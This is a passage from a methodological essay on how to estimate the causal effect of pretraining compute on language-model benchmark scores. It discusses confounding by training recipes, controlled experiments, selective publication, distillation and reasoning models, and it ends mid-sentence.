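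In Whitfill's simulations, which were based on the real dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume. The simulations still show that moderate selection could produce large errors, and that correcting an observational estimate requires knowing at least the direction of the selection.

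### What fixed effects remove and what they leave

Developer fixed effects remove any advantage that adds the same amount to all of a developer's models, such as having a consistently skilled team. They don't remove the effects of changes between model generations. For example, the Qwen team added both text and mathematical data for Qwen2.5, so the compute coefficient could include any benefit of the mathematical data beyond the general trend.

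Differences in training recipes seem to be large. Even after adjustment for developer and period, a 41-fold spread in efficiency on MMLU-Pro remains. We can't tell from this spread whether the remaining recipe differences are confounded with compute, because regression always makes the residuals uncorrelated with compute in the data.

Family fixed effects, with Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 treated as separate families, control for recipe changes between generations but not for recipe differences between sizes, such as better data filtering for the largest model. The remaining comparisons are mostly between models with different parameter counts.

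Giving each model family its own starting level also leaves far fewer comparisons. Cai and colleagues' dataset has 285 models in 170 families, so at most 115 independent comparisons remain, and at least 55 families contribute nothing because they have only one model. The range of compute is also narrower within a family. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, whereas the Llama 3 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters span a factor of about 50, and Llama-2 spans a factor of 10.

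When compute varies less, any remaining confounding can bias the estimate more. In the invented example, suppose B trained its larger model on better text, which added 3 points and raised that model's score to 39. The slope through all four models would rise from 9.2 to 10.1. The slope with developer fixed effects would rise more, from 6 to 7.5, but it would still be the better estimate.

Random errors in the compute estimates have the opposite effect, pulling the slope towards zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that true log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 0.9 across all models and 0.4 within developers, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. The pooled slope would be about 7% too small and the within-developer slope about 28% too small. The bias may be smaller within a model family, because an error in the shared token count affects every model size equally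 and cancels out.

A fixed effect also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative in its appendix on scale-dependent progress, where A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In that case, better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, and a constant multiple cannot describe their benefit. Mertens and colleagues tested for a related pattern by letting the compute coefficient change over time. It rose by 0.13 and 0.16 in the two later periods, but neither increase was statistically significant.

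### Instruments and natural experiments

Another way to deal with hidden recipes is to find an instrument, a variable Z that changes compute but is unrelated to recipe quality and affects scores only through compute. The effect is then

β = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, log C)

Suppose an accident at a chip factory delayed deliveries to a random half of developers. If those developers trained with a tenth of the compute and scored 6 points lower on average than the others, the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute would be 6 points. This estimate is valid only if the developers didn't use the delay to improve their data. Whitfill recommends either an instrument like this delay or experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms.

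A search found no published study that uses an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of base-model compute on benchmark scores. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses local wages as an instrument to study how AI companies substitute compute for researchers. Wages wouldn't be a valid instrument for estimating compute's effect on scores, because a company that pays more may also hire better researchers.

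The closest thing to a natural experiment is the series of US restrictions on exports of NVIDIA chips. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference summary, reports that benchmark performance rose after successive rounds of restrictions. By itself, this is weak evidence about the effect of compute, since scores were rising in general and a fall in compute may have slowed the rise.

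Export controls would be a doubtful instrument even with a good comparison group, because they probably changed training recipes as well as compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards areas such as compression and more efficient fine-tuning. If the controls led developers to find better methods, those methods would offset some of the capability lost from having less compute, and estimates using this instrument would understate compute's effect.

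Researchers have found natural experiments for other questions about language models. König and colleagues describe one that compares word fragments just above and below the cutoff for inclusion in a model's vocabulary, where inclusion is close to random. One training run contains thousands of such fragments but has only one compute total, so a similar study of compute would need an arbitrary cutoff or accident that affected many separate training runs.

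## Comparison with controlled training experiments

Researchers who train their own models can set the amount of compute themselves, so they don't need an outside event, such as an accident at a chip factory, to change it. They can also keep the data mix and post-training the same for every model, so differences between developers can't confound the results. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning on IFEval and Singh's leakage test were also experiments, but neither changed base-model compute. Experiments that do change it are expensive, and most use much smaller models than the leading ones on the leaderboard.

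### More text or a larger network

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models from scratch. Their base models have 0.5, 1 or 4 billion parameters and saw between 10 and 320 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the main comparison, the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models then went through the same stages:

- continued pretraining on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to limit forgetting
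- supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions
- in some versions, reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems

In the table, compute includes only the training on FineWeb-Edu. The general score is the base model's average, before the mathematical stage, on six tests of common sense and school science. In these tests, the model picks the most likely completion. The mathematics score averages GSM8K and MATH, and the last column averages tests on code, logic, tables and common sense.

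| Base model | Compute (FLOPs) | General score | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Mathematics, with reinforcement learning | Other reasoning, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 80 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 51.9 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| 1B, 160 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 52.3 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 28.2 |
| 1B, 320 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 52.5 | 14.1 | 20.1 | 28.3 |
| 4B, 80 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 50.2 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 28.2 |
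| 4B, 160 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 55.3 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

Increasing the 1B model's training data from 20 to 80 billion tokens raised its general score by 5.4 points. Another fourfold increase, to 320 billion, added only 0.6 points to the general score and about 2 to the mathematics score. Qi and colleagues report that gains saturate at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Some general reasoning results got worse. After reinforcement learning, the share of non-mathematical problems that the 1B model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 65.3% at 80 billion tokens to 62.6% at 320 billion.

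Returns diminish faster here than the Chinchilla formula implies. With the constants used earlier, the formula predicts that the first fourfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 19% and the next by 15%. A network of this size can score higher on these tests, since Llama-3.2-1B, trained on 9 trillion tokens, scores 55.3. The training settings or the narrow corpus may have contributed to the plateau.

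With 80 billion tokens, the 4B model did worse than the 1B model on both the general tests and mathematics, but with 160 billion it did much better. Qi and colleagues conclude that a larger model performs better only when trained on enough text. But the 4B model also had a lower learning rate and used batches twice as large, so it made half as many updates on the same text. These settings may have left it undertrained at 80 billion tokens. If so, the comparison reflects the settings as well as network size.

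The same problem affects the comparison at equal compute, where the 1B model trained on 320 billion tokens did better than the 4B model trained on 80 billion. The Chinchilla formula predicts the opposite. The table's compute figures also leave out the mathematical stage, which takes four times as much compute for the 4B model. With that stage included, the 4B model used about 40% more compute than the 1B model and still did worse.

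### Mathematical text and general capability

The five base models rank in the same order on the general tests as on mathematics after fine-tuning, which fits the cascade argument but doesn't establish it.

The choice of training text can greatly improve mathematical capability without improving general capability as measured here. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model with 160 billion tokens both with and without continued pretraining on mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 21.0% with that stage and 6.0% without it. The stage also lowered the general score, although mixing in some of the original text made the drop smaller.

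The mathematical stage increased the number of pretraining tokens by less than a third. No control model received another 50 billion tokens of general text instead, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of additional training from that of the change in text. But doubling the general text from 160 to 320 billion tokens added only 1.3 points to the mathematics average, so most of the 15-point gain probably came from the content of the text.

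*EvoLM* also helps show how large the differences between developers can be. Pythia-1B, trained on 300 billion tokens of other text, scores 46.2 on the same general tests, compared with 52.5 for the 1B model trained on 320 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. This 6.3-point gap is slightly larger than the gain Qi and colleagues got from using 16 times as much text in their own recipe. Some of the gap reflects how closely the training text resembles the tests. The two models differ by 13 points on the easier set of ARC science questions but are level on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

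Qi and colleagues use published models to support their claim about saturation. They point out that TinyLlama-1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and did little better than their own 1B model. That comparison is observational, and the difference in training text could explain the similar performance as easily as saturation could.

### Reinforcement learning after longer pretraining

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, written as sequences of moves. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward only if it played every move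 of a puzzle's solution correctly.

The main analysis uses 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, across four network sizes. Shen and colleagues summarise them with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is accuracy on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is pretraining loss, N is the parameter count, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f(L) is the accuracy after 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain in accuracy from each further tenfold increase in C_RL.

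Longer pretraining lowered the loss, and models with lower loss did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. By the fitted formula, reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises accuracy from 24% to 30%. Models with more pretraining also improved faster. At a given network size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, depending on which runs the fit included.

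Because Shen and colleagues chose N and T themselves, the effects of size and text are causal within their recipe. They did not set the loss directly, so lowering it another way, such as by choosing different games, might not improve puzzle accuracy by the same amount.

Two details of the training could distort the measured effect of size. Every model had the same peak learning rate in pretraining, which may have disadvantaged the larger ones. Fine-tuning omitted an intended change to how the models represent word positions, and a later check showed that this omission hurt the smaller models most.

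The effect of extra text may also be unusually large in chess. In the fitted loss formula, the exponent for tokens is 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language in the figures Shen and colleagues cite.

To check the result on language, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with more pretraining again reached higher accuracy and improved faster.

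A checkpoint from the middle of a long run can be misleading because it hasn't had the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls. Qi and colleagues compared a 40-billion-token checkpoint with a model from a complete run of that length. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint solved 9% of the easiest MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the model from the complete run solved 18%. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by separately finishing each checkpoint's training on 5 billion tokens with a falling learning rate.

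Shen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the plateau in *EvoLM*. They attribute the plateau to diminishing returns in pretraining loss, which would carry over to accuracy after reinforcement learning. The difference in training text may matter just as much. Most of the text added in Shen and colleagues' mathematics run was mathematical, while Qi and colleagues added general web pages, so the mathematics run can't separate the benefit of more compute from the benefit of more mathematical text.

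One explanation for the moving mathematics boundary that Zhang and colleagues found is that larger base models gain more from better post-training. The controlled experiments show that this interaction can occur, but they don't show that it caused the change among published models.

How developers divide compute between training stages also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports another controlled experiment in which, with total compute fixed, adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

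### Forecasting from models that score near zero

If every small model scores close to zero on a benchmark, its scores don't show whether extra compute is bringing the models closer to solving it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) addresses this with three methods that make the benchmark easier by adjustable amounts. The first shows the model the beginning of a correct solution, and the second shows it the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps choose each word.

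They then fit one curve to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. F is a floor, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. Within the curve, increasing H by ΔH has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂ΔH/β₁). Small models given help can therefore show the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

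The best test uses Delphi, a series of base models with compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to Marin's model page *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a single recipe turns each compute budget into a model configuration. Without help, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs gets at most 2% on GSM8K, while the largest gets 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and help from the stronger model. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low.

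Random variation between training runs had a large effect on forecast error. With one run at each budget, the hinted forecasts missed by an average of 10.2 points across different choices of which models to fit. With three runs at almost every budget, the average error was 3.3 points. Most published models come from a single run, so comparisons between neighbouring sizes in a family probably contain a lot of this noise.

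The method also works on harder mathematics. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score near 100% on AIME competition problems, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by only 3 percentage points. However, these are published, post-trained models, and the fit uses their parameter counts instead of their compute. Only the GSM8K forecast uses a series of models trained at different scales with the same recipe.

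### Why other forecasts fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much less optimistic about forecasting task accuracy. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier controlled study that related accuracy to pretraining loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

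The two results conflict less than they appear to. Lourie and colleagues count a task as irregular if accuracy stays near the floor and then climbs steeply, which is the case hints are designed for. Hints are less likely to help with a task where accuracy rises and then falls, because the hinted curve can't change direction. Compute can still affect a task whose trend is irregular. In one experiment, accuracy on the reading test BoolQ showed no trend, but only because the models' losses were too similar.

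Changes in data can reverse a trend. Lourie and colleagues used the conversational test CoQA to compare models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the researchers measured loss on C4's text, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on programming code.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This helps explain why Shen and colleagues found a clean relationship, and why we shouldn't expect the same relationship across developers who train on different data. Small changes in the test can also matter. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one experiment but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.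 Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

### The size of the effects

To make some of the experimental and observational results comparable, the table converts each difference into a rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. The mathematics scores from *EvoLM* were measured after supervised fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Change in compute | Score (%) | Rise in log-odds per tenfold |
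|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 1B model, 80 to 320 billion tokens | 12.1 → 14.1 | 0.3 |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 4B model, 80 to 160 billion tokens | 11.3 → 22.0 | 2.6 |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 1B to 4B, 80 billion tokens | 12.1 → 11.3 | −0.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 1B to 4B, 160 billion tokens | 12.8 → 22.0 | 1.1 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | Delphi, 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOPs | 0.5–2 → 25.9 | 1.4–2.1 |
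| Ruan and colleagues, GSM8K (observational) | Llama-2 line | – | 2.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, MATH Level 5 (observational) | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B | 23 → 29 | about 1 |

The estimates mostly agree in direction, and those from Delphi and Llama-2 are also similar in size. At 10²³ FLOPs, Ruan and colleagues' Llama-2 line gives 19% on GSM8K, not far below Delphi's 25.9%. I put limited weight on this similarity because the prompts and marking differ, and scores of 1% or 2% may be mostly noise. Still, it is some evidence that slopes within a consistent published family can be about right.

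In *EvoLM*, the same recipe gives slopes from −0.1 to 2.6, depending on the starting point and on whether the extra compute goes into more text or more parameters. This range is more informative than any average. Observational studies that estimate a single slope for log FLOPs average over this variation, so their estimates depend on which kinds of models developers published.

Mertens and colleagues' adjusted estimate for general capability was 0.79 on MMLU-Pro. *EvoLM* doesn't yield a comparable figure because its general score averages tests with different chances of guessing correctly. We therefore can't use these experiments to check whether compute affects general capability more than mathematical capability.

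### Code in pretraining

Research on training language models on code shows how much a controlled experiment can change the question being answered. Several researchers had compared published models trained on code with models that weren't. Some found that code helped with tasks such as tracking objects in a story, while others found no benefit on tests from cognitive psychology. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that such comparisons often can't hold the amount of training fixed. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so the two differ in both the content and the amount of training.

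Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of code and ordinary text, with five random seeds for each mixture. In one design, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens in total, so more code meant less ordinary text. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code for some. For the second design, they also trained control models on the same total number of tokens without code, which separates the effect of code from the effect of longer training.

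The effect of adding code to the training data depended on the task. More code improved arithmetic, with a peak at 40–50% code when the total amount of training data was fixed. It also helped models translate sentences into logical formulas. But it reduced performance on general knowledge and on some purely linguistic tasks, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. Earlier studies may have disagreed because they tested different abilities.

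Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, but their test of the average effect does not establish this. For multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training data fixed, the average effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The clear findings were that code made performance more variable across tasks and increased the largest gains.

Even the benefit for arithmetic may not extend to mathematics generally, since training on code hardly changed GSM8K scores in Liu and colleagues' much shorter runs.

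The same design would be useful for studying compute. Training models of several sizes on equal amounts of additional mathematical or general text would show how much of the gain in *EvoLM* comes from compute, how much comes from mathematical content, and whether the benefit of that content grows with model size.

### Small scale, one recipe and one corpus

Llama-3-8B used almost 190 times as much compute as the largest *EvoLM* model in the table, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 380 times as much as the largest Delphi model. Extrapolating that far is risky. In *EvoLM*, a larger network didn't help with mathematics at 80 billion training tokens but did at 160 billion. In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues left out one network size at a time, fitted their formula to the rest, and tested it on the omitted size. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller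 sizes and 4.8 for the largest, the only one that required extrapolating upwards.

An experiment with a single corpus also can't measure how the effect of compute depends on the training text. *EvoLM* pretrained its base models on educational web pages and added nearly all the mathematical text later, in a fixed amount. It therefore can't show the effect of increasing compute and mathematical text together, as Qwen2.5 did.

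Experiments with one fixed training recipe can't show what a developer could achieve with a larger budget if it were free to redesign everything. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign budgets to different teams and let each team change its data and methods.

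## What published evaluations cannot identify

Published evaluations cover much larger models than the controlled experiments do, but a causal claim based on them needs extra assumptions. König and colleagues group the ways such a claim can fail under four kinds of validity:

- **Statistical validity:** does the estimate reflect a real pattern, or the chance features of a small sample?
- **Internal validity:** is the pattern a causal effect?
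- **External validity:** does the effect also hold for the training recipe and scale of interest?
- **Construct validity:** do the recorded treatment and outcome match the ones in the research question?

Pooling model families makes the estimated effect of compute more precise but less specific to any one training recipe. Estimating the effect for a single recipe requires more models per family than most developers release.

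### Why the data cannot test exchangeability

Suppose a small developer's model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scores 30, and a large developer's model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, scores 36. The table gives two explanations for the difference, with the observed scores in bold.

| Explanation | Developer | Score at 10²³ FLOPs | Score at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute adds 6 points | Small | **30** | 36 |
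| Compute adds 6 points | Large | 30 | **36** |
| The large developer has a better recipe | Small | **30** | 30 |
| The large developer has a better recipe | Large | 36 | **36** |

The bold numbers are the same under both explanations. With a thousand more pairs like this one, we could measure the 6-point gap precisely and still not know which explanation is right. Recording more about the recipes can rule out particular differences between developers, but an unrecorded difference could always produce the same scores.

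Evidence for exchangeability therefore has to come from experiments or from knowledge of how developers chose their budgets. König and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used the causal methods that could relax this assumption, partly because adjusting for a confounder requires data on it.

### Thousands of entries, few base models

Jin and colleagues matched 3,360 leaderboard entries to base models. Suppose these entries came from 40 base models, with 84 descendants each. Suppose also that, after accounting for compute, the scores of two descendants of the same base model have a correlation of 0.8. Both numbers are assumptions. The design effect measures how much information the correlation removes:

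1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 83 × 0.8 ≈ 67

Here m is the number of descendants per base model and ρ is the correlation. Dividing 3,360 by 67 gives about 50 effective observations. Treating all the entries as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √67, or about 8.2.

More fine-tuned models would hardly help. Another 3,360 from the same 40 base models would leave the effective number at about 50, because it can't exceed 40/0.8 = 50. Spreading the original 3,360 entries over 80 base models would raise the effective number to about 99.

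Real groups are also very unequal. In the early leaderboard data, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B alone had more than two thirds of the descendants of the ten largest groups. If every entry counts equally, the equivalent number of equal-sized groups is

(Σm)² / Σm²

which is at most 4 for those ten. Base models from one developer aren't fully independent either.

### Errors in compute and in base-model labels

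Random errors in log compute shrink the estimated slope by the factor

V / (V + Vₑ)

where V is the variance of true log compute and Vₑ is the variance of the errors. Thousands of entries don't average these errors out, because all the descendants of a base model share the same wrong number.

Systematic errors in compute estimates can bias the slope in either direction. Suppose increasing compute from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOPs raises the score from 30 to 36. If the smaller model was trained on text that another model wrote, an analyst might record its compute as 10²²·⁵ FLOPs. The estimated slope would then be 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, instead of 6. If the analyst instead underestimated the larger model's compute by the same factor, the estimated slope would be 12.

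König and colleagues cite a method that estimates a model's parameter count from its knowledge of facts. Using such estimates for closed models to study how compute affects knowledge would be partly circular, because the estimates already depend on what the models know.

Wrong base-model labels matter when the two base models differ in compute. Confusing Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B hardly changes the recorded compute. But suppose a developer used Llama's architecture to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, and gave it an uninformative name. Jin and colleagues' matching program might label it a descendant of Llama-3-8B and assign it 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, 15 times the true amount.

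### Selective publication

Some laboratories test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score, according to research that König and colleagues cite. If the variants' scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will score about 3 points above their average. If only developers with large budgets can afford to test ten variants, those 3 points will look like an effect of compute.

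Selection can also hide an effect. In the following invented example, high compute adds 10 points under every recipe:

| | Ordinary recipe | Good recipe | Excellent recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| High compute | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose developers publish only models that score at least 20. The low-compute model with the ordinary recipe is left out, so the published low-compute models average 25 and the high-compute models average 30. The apparent effect of compute is then 5 points, when the true effect is 10.

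Recipe and compute were unrelated before publication, but the published low-compute models have better recipes on average than the published high-compute models. Recipe and compute both affect the decision to publish, which makes that decision a collider, and looking only at published models therefore creates an association between them. Comparing models with the same recipe would recover the 10 points, but only if developers had documented their recipes.

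### When one model trains another

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. It breaks the assumption of no interference, because the student's score then depends on the teacher's compute. The dependence can run through several models. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 was partly distilled from a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that had been built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. The published R1 was then built on V3.

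When a student model learns from a teacher model, "the effect of compute" has at least two meanings. Suppose the student gains 4 points from a tenfold increase in its own training compute and 3 points from a tenfold increase in its teacher's. Increasing only the student's compute then adds 4 points, while increasing both adds 7.

A regression on the student's compute could give either answer or neither, depending on how developers pair students with teachers. The slope could be 7 if larger students also have larger teachers, or fall below 4 if developers use their largest teachers for their smallest students.

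Adding the teacher's compute to the student's wouldn't solve this, because one teacher can serve many students and its training compute would be counted again for each. The compute used to generate the text is easier to assign. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter teacher would need about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to write 1 trillion tokens, which is more than Meta used to pretrain Llama-3-8B.

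### Reinforcement learning and current models

Most of the evidence about compute comes from models released before mid-2025. Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Base-model compute doesn't include this training or the compute the model uses to answer.

Epoch AI measured the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

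1. Fit an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one developer's series of models.
2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide this by the compute of the model it was probably built from.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved on GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score by about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Across several models and benchmarks, the equivalent increase ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from, so adding reinforcement learning to the FLOP count would explain little of a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase.

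Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (on a logarithmic scale) to training and half to extended thinking, which made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. The gain also depended on the subject. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Leaving out post-training can therefore distort comparisons between mathematics and general capability.

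The method treats the fitted curve as the causal effect of pretraining compute, so any confounding in the curve also biases its estimates. If half the slope came from better recipes, then on a straight stretch of the curve, o1's gain would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 81 (9²) instead of 9. Epoch AI warns that ignoring other algorithmic progress could make its estimates too low.

Newer evidence uses pretraining loss instead of compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, uses Anthropic's version of a capability index developed by Epoch AI:

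| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and, according to Epoch AI, probably used more training compute than o1, yet it scored lower than both o1 and o3. Someone who compared GPT-4.5 with o1 but ignored post-training might conclude that compute reduces capability.

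Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight reasoning models improve each year for reasons that pretraining loss misses. The analysis fits

capability index = a + b · loss + d · release date

to 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the loss of each model's base model. The index rose by 6.9 points a year at constant loss (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

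These 6.9 points include the effects of better post-training, longer thinking and any strengths of the base model that its loss doesn't capture. They are also the gain at constant loss, not constant compute. If newer models reach the same loss with less compute, the yearly gain at constant compute will be larger.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found both a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Any correction for reasoning models therefore has to depend on the date as well as the type of model, so a constant bonus wouldn't be enough.

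### The relation between compute and loss can shift

Loss is closer to pretraining than benchmark scores are, so its relation to compute might seem more stable. But algorithms also affect it. A simple formula is

L = E + A · (gC)^(−α)

where g measures how efficiently the developer's methods use compute. E, A and α are constants. If the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated had continued, g would rise eightfold in two years, or between 3-fold and 28-fold at the ends of their 95% confidence interval (about 5 to 14 months). A curve fitted to older models would then predict too high a loss for new ones.

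The relation may have shifted at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the base-model loss of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses, excluding OpenAI's internal model, and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

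If g were constant and compute grew by the same factor every year, the formula would predict the loss to fall more slowly over time, because the part of the loss above E would shrink by a constant percentage each year. Either compute started growing much faster, or OpenAI began using it more efficiently, or both. The data can't separate these explanations, because OpenAI published loss by release date without compute figures.

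OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the company fixed problems that had held back pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used spare compute to scale up. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow and the later one unusually fast, and neither would be a reliable basis for estimating the effect of compute.

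Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Training on more code would lower the loss on a codebase without an equal gain elsewhere. This made little difference in Ivanov's data, since the results were similar for code, web text and other material. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even if the model is no better. But the new way of dividing text came with GPT-4o, so it wouldn't by itself explain an acceleration in 2026.

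OpenAI also reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results once the loss reached about 0.76. This is consistent with better pretraining improving mathematics, but thezvi points out that many things were improving at the same time. Applying the newest post-training to an older base model would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If the older model produced similar results, the lower loss would not have been necessary.

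Adjusting for release date might not be enough either, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such a method increases the return to extra compute for developers who adopt it, so their curve of capability against compute becomes steeper rather than only shifting.

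### A stronger study

A better observational study would start by describing the experiment it is trying to imitate. For example: take a documented recipe, train it at two levels of compute ten times apart, keep the data mix and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and give both base models the same post-training. Stating this in advance settles which of the several treatments called "more compute" the study is about. The researchers would then:

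1. Collect many base models, with several levels of compute for each period and type of training data. They would record parameters, tokens, repeated passes and teacher models separately, and give a range for each compute estimate.
2. Include unsuccessful and unreleased models where developers will share them, to reduce publication bias.
3. Give every base model the same post-training, repeated with several random seeds and learning rates, and the same limit on the length of answers. They would report scores before and after this stage, because the two answer different questions.
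4. Test mathematics and general reasoning with questions written after the newest model's training data was collected, and accept any correct form of an answer.
5. Fix the analysis in advance, adjust for recorded features of the recipe, and calculate standard errors that treat all the descendants of one base model as a single cluster. Clustering by developer would be a useful check.

The precision of the estimated slope of score on log₁₀ compute depends largely on the number of base models. If the scores of base models with equal compute have standard deviation σ, and log₁₀ compute has standard deviation s across n independent base models, the standard error of the slope is roughly σ/(s√n). With σ = 10 points, s = 0.9 and n = 40, the standard error is about 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Halving that error would take 160 base models. Mertens and colleagues' leaderboard data covers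 211 base models, but many of the models' developers have not published the data mix.

Even this study could miss a confounder, so it should include a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. For an ordinary linear regression, the largest bias that a hidden variable could cause is

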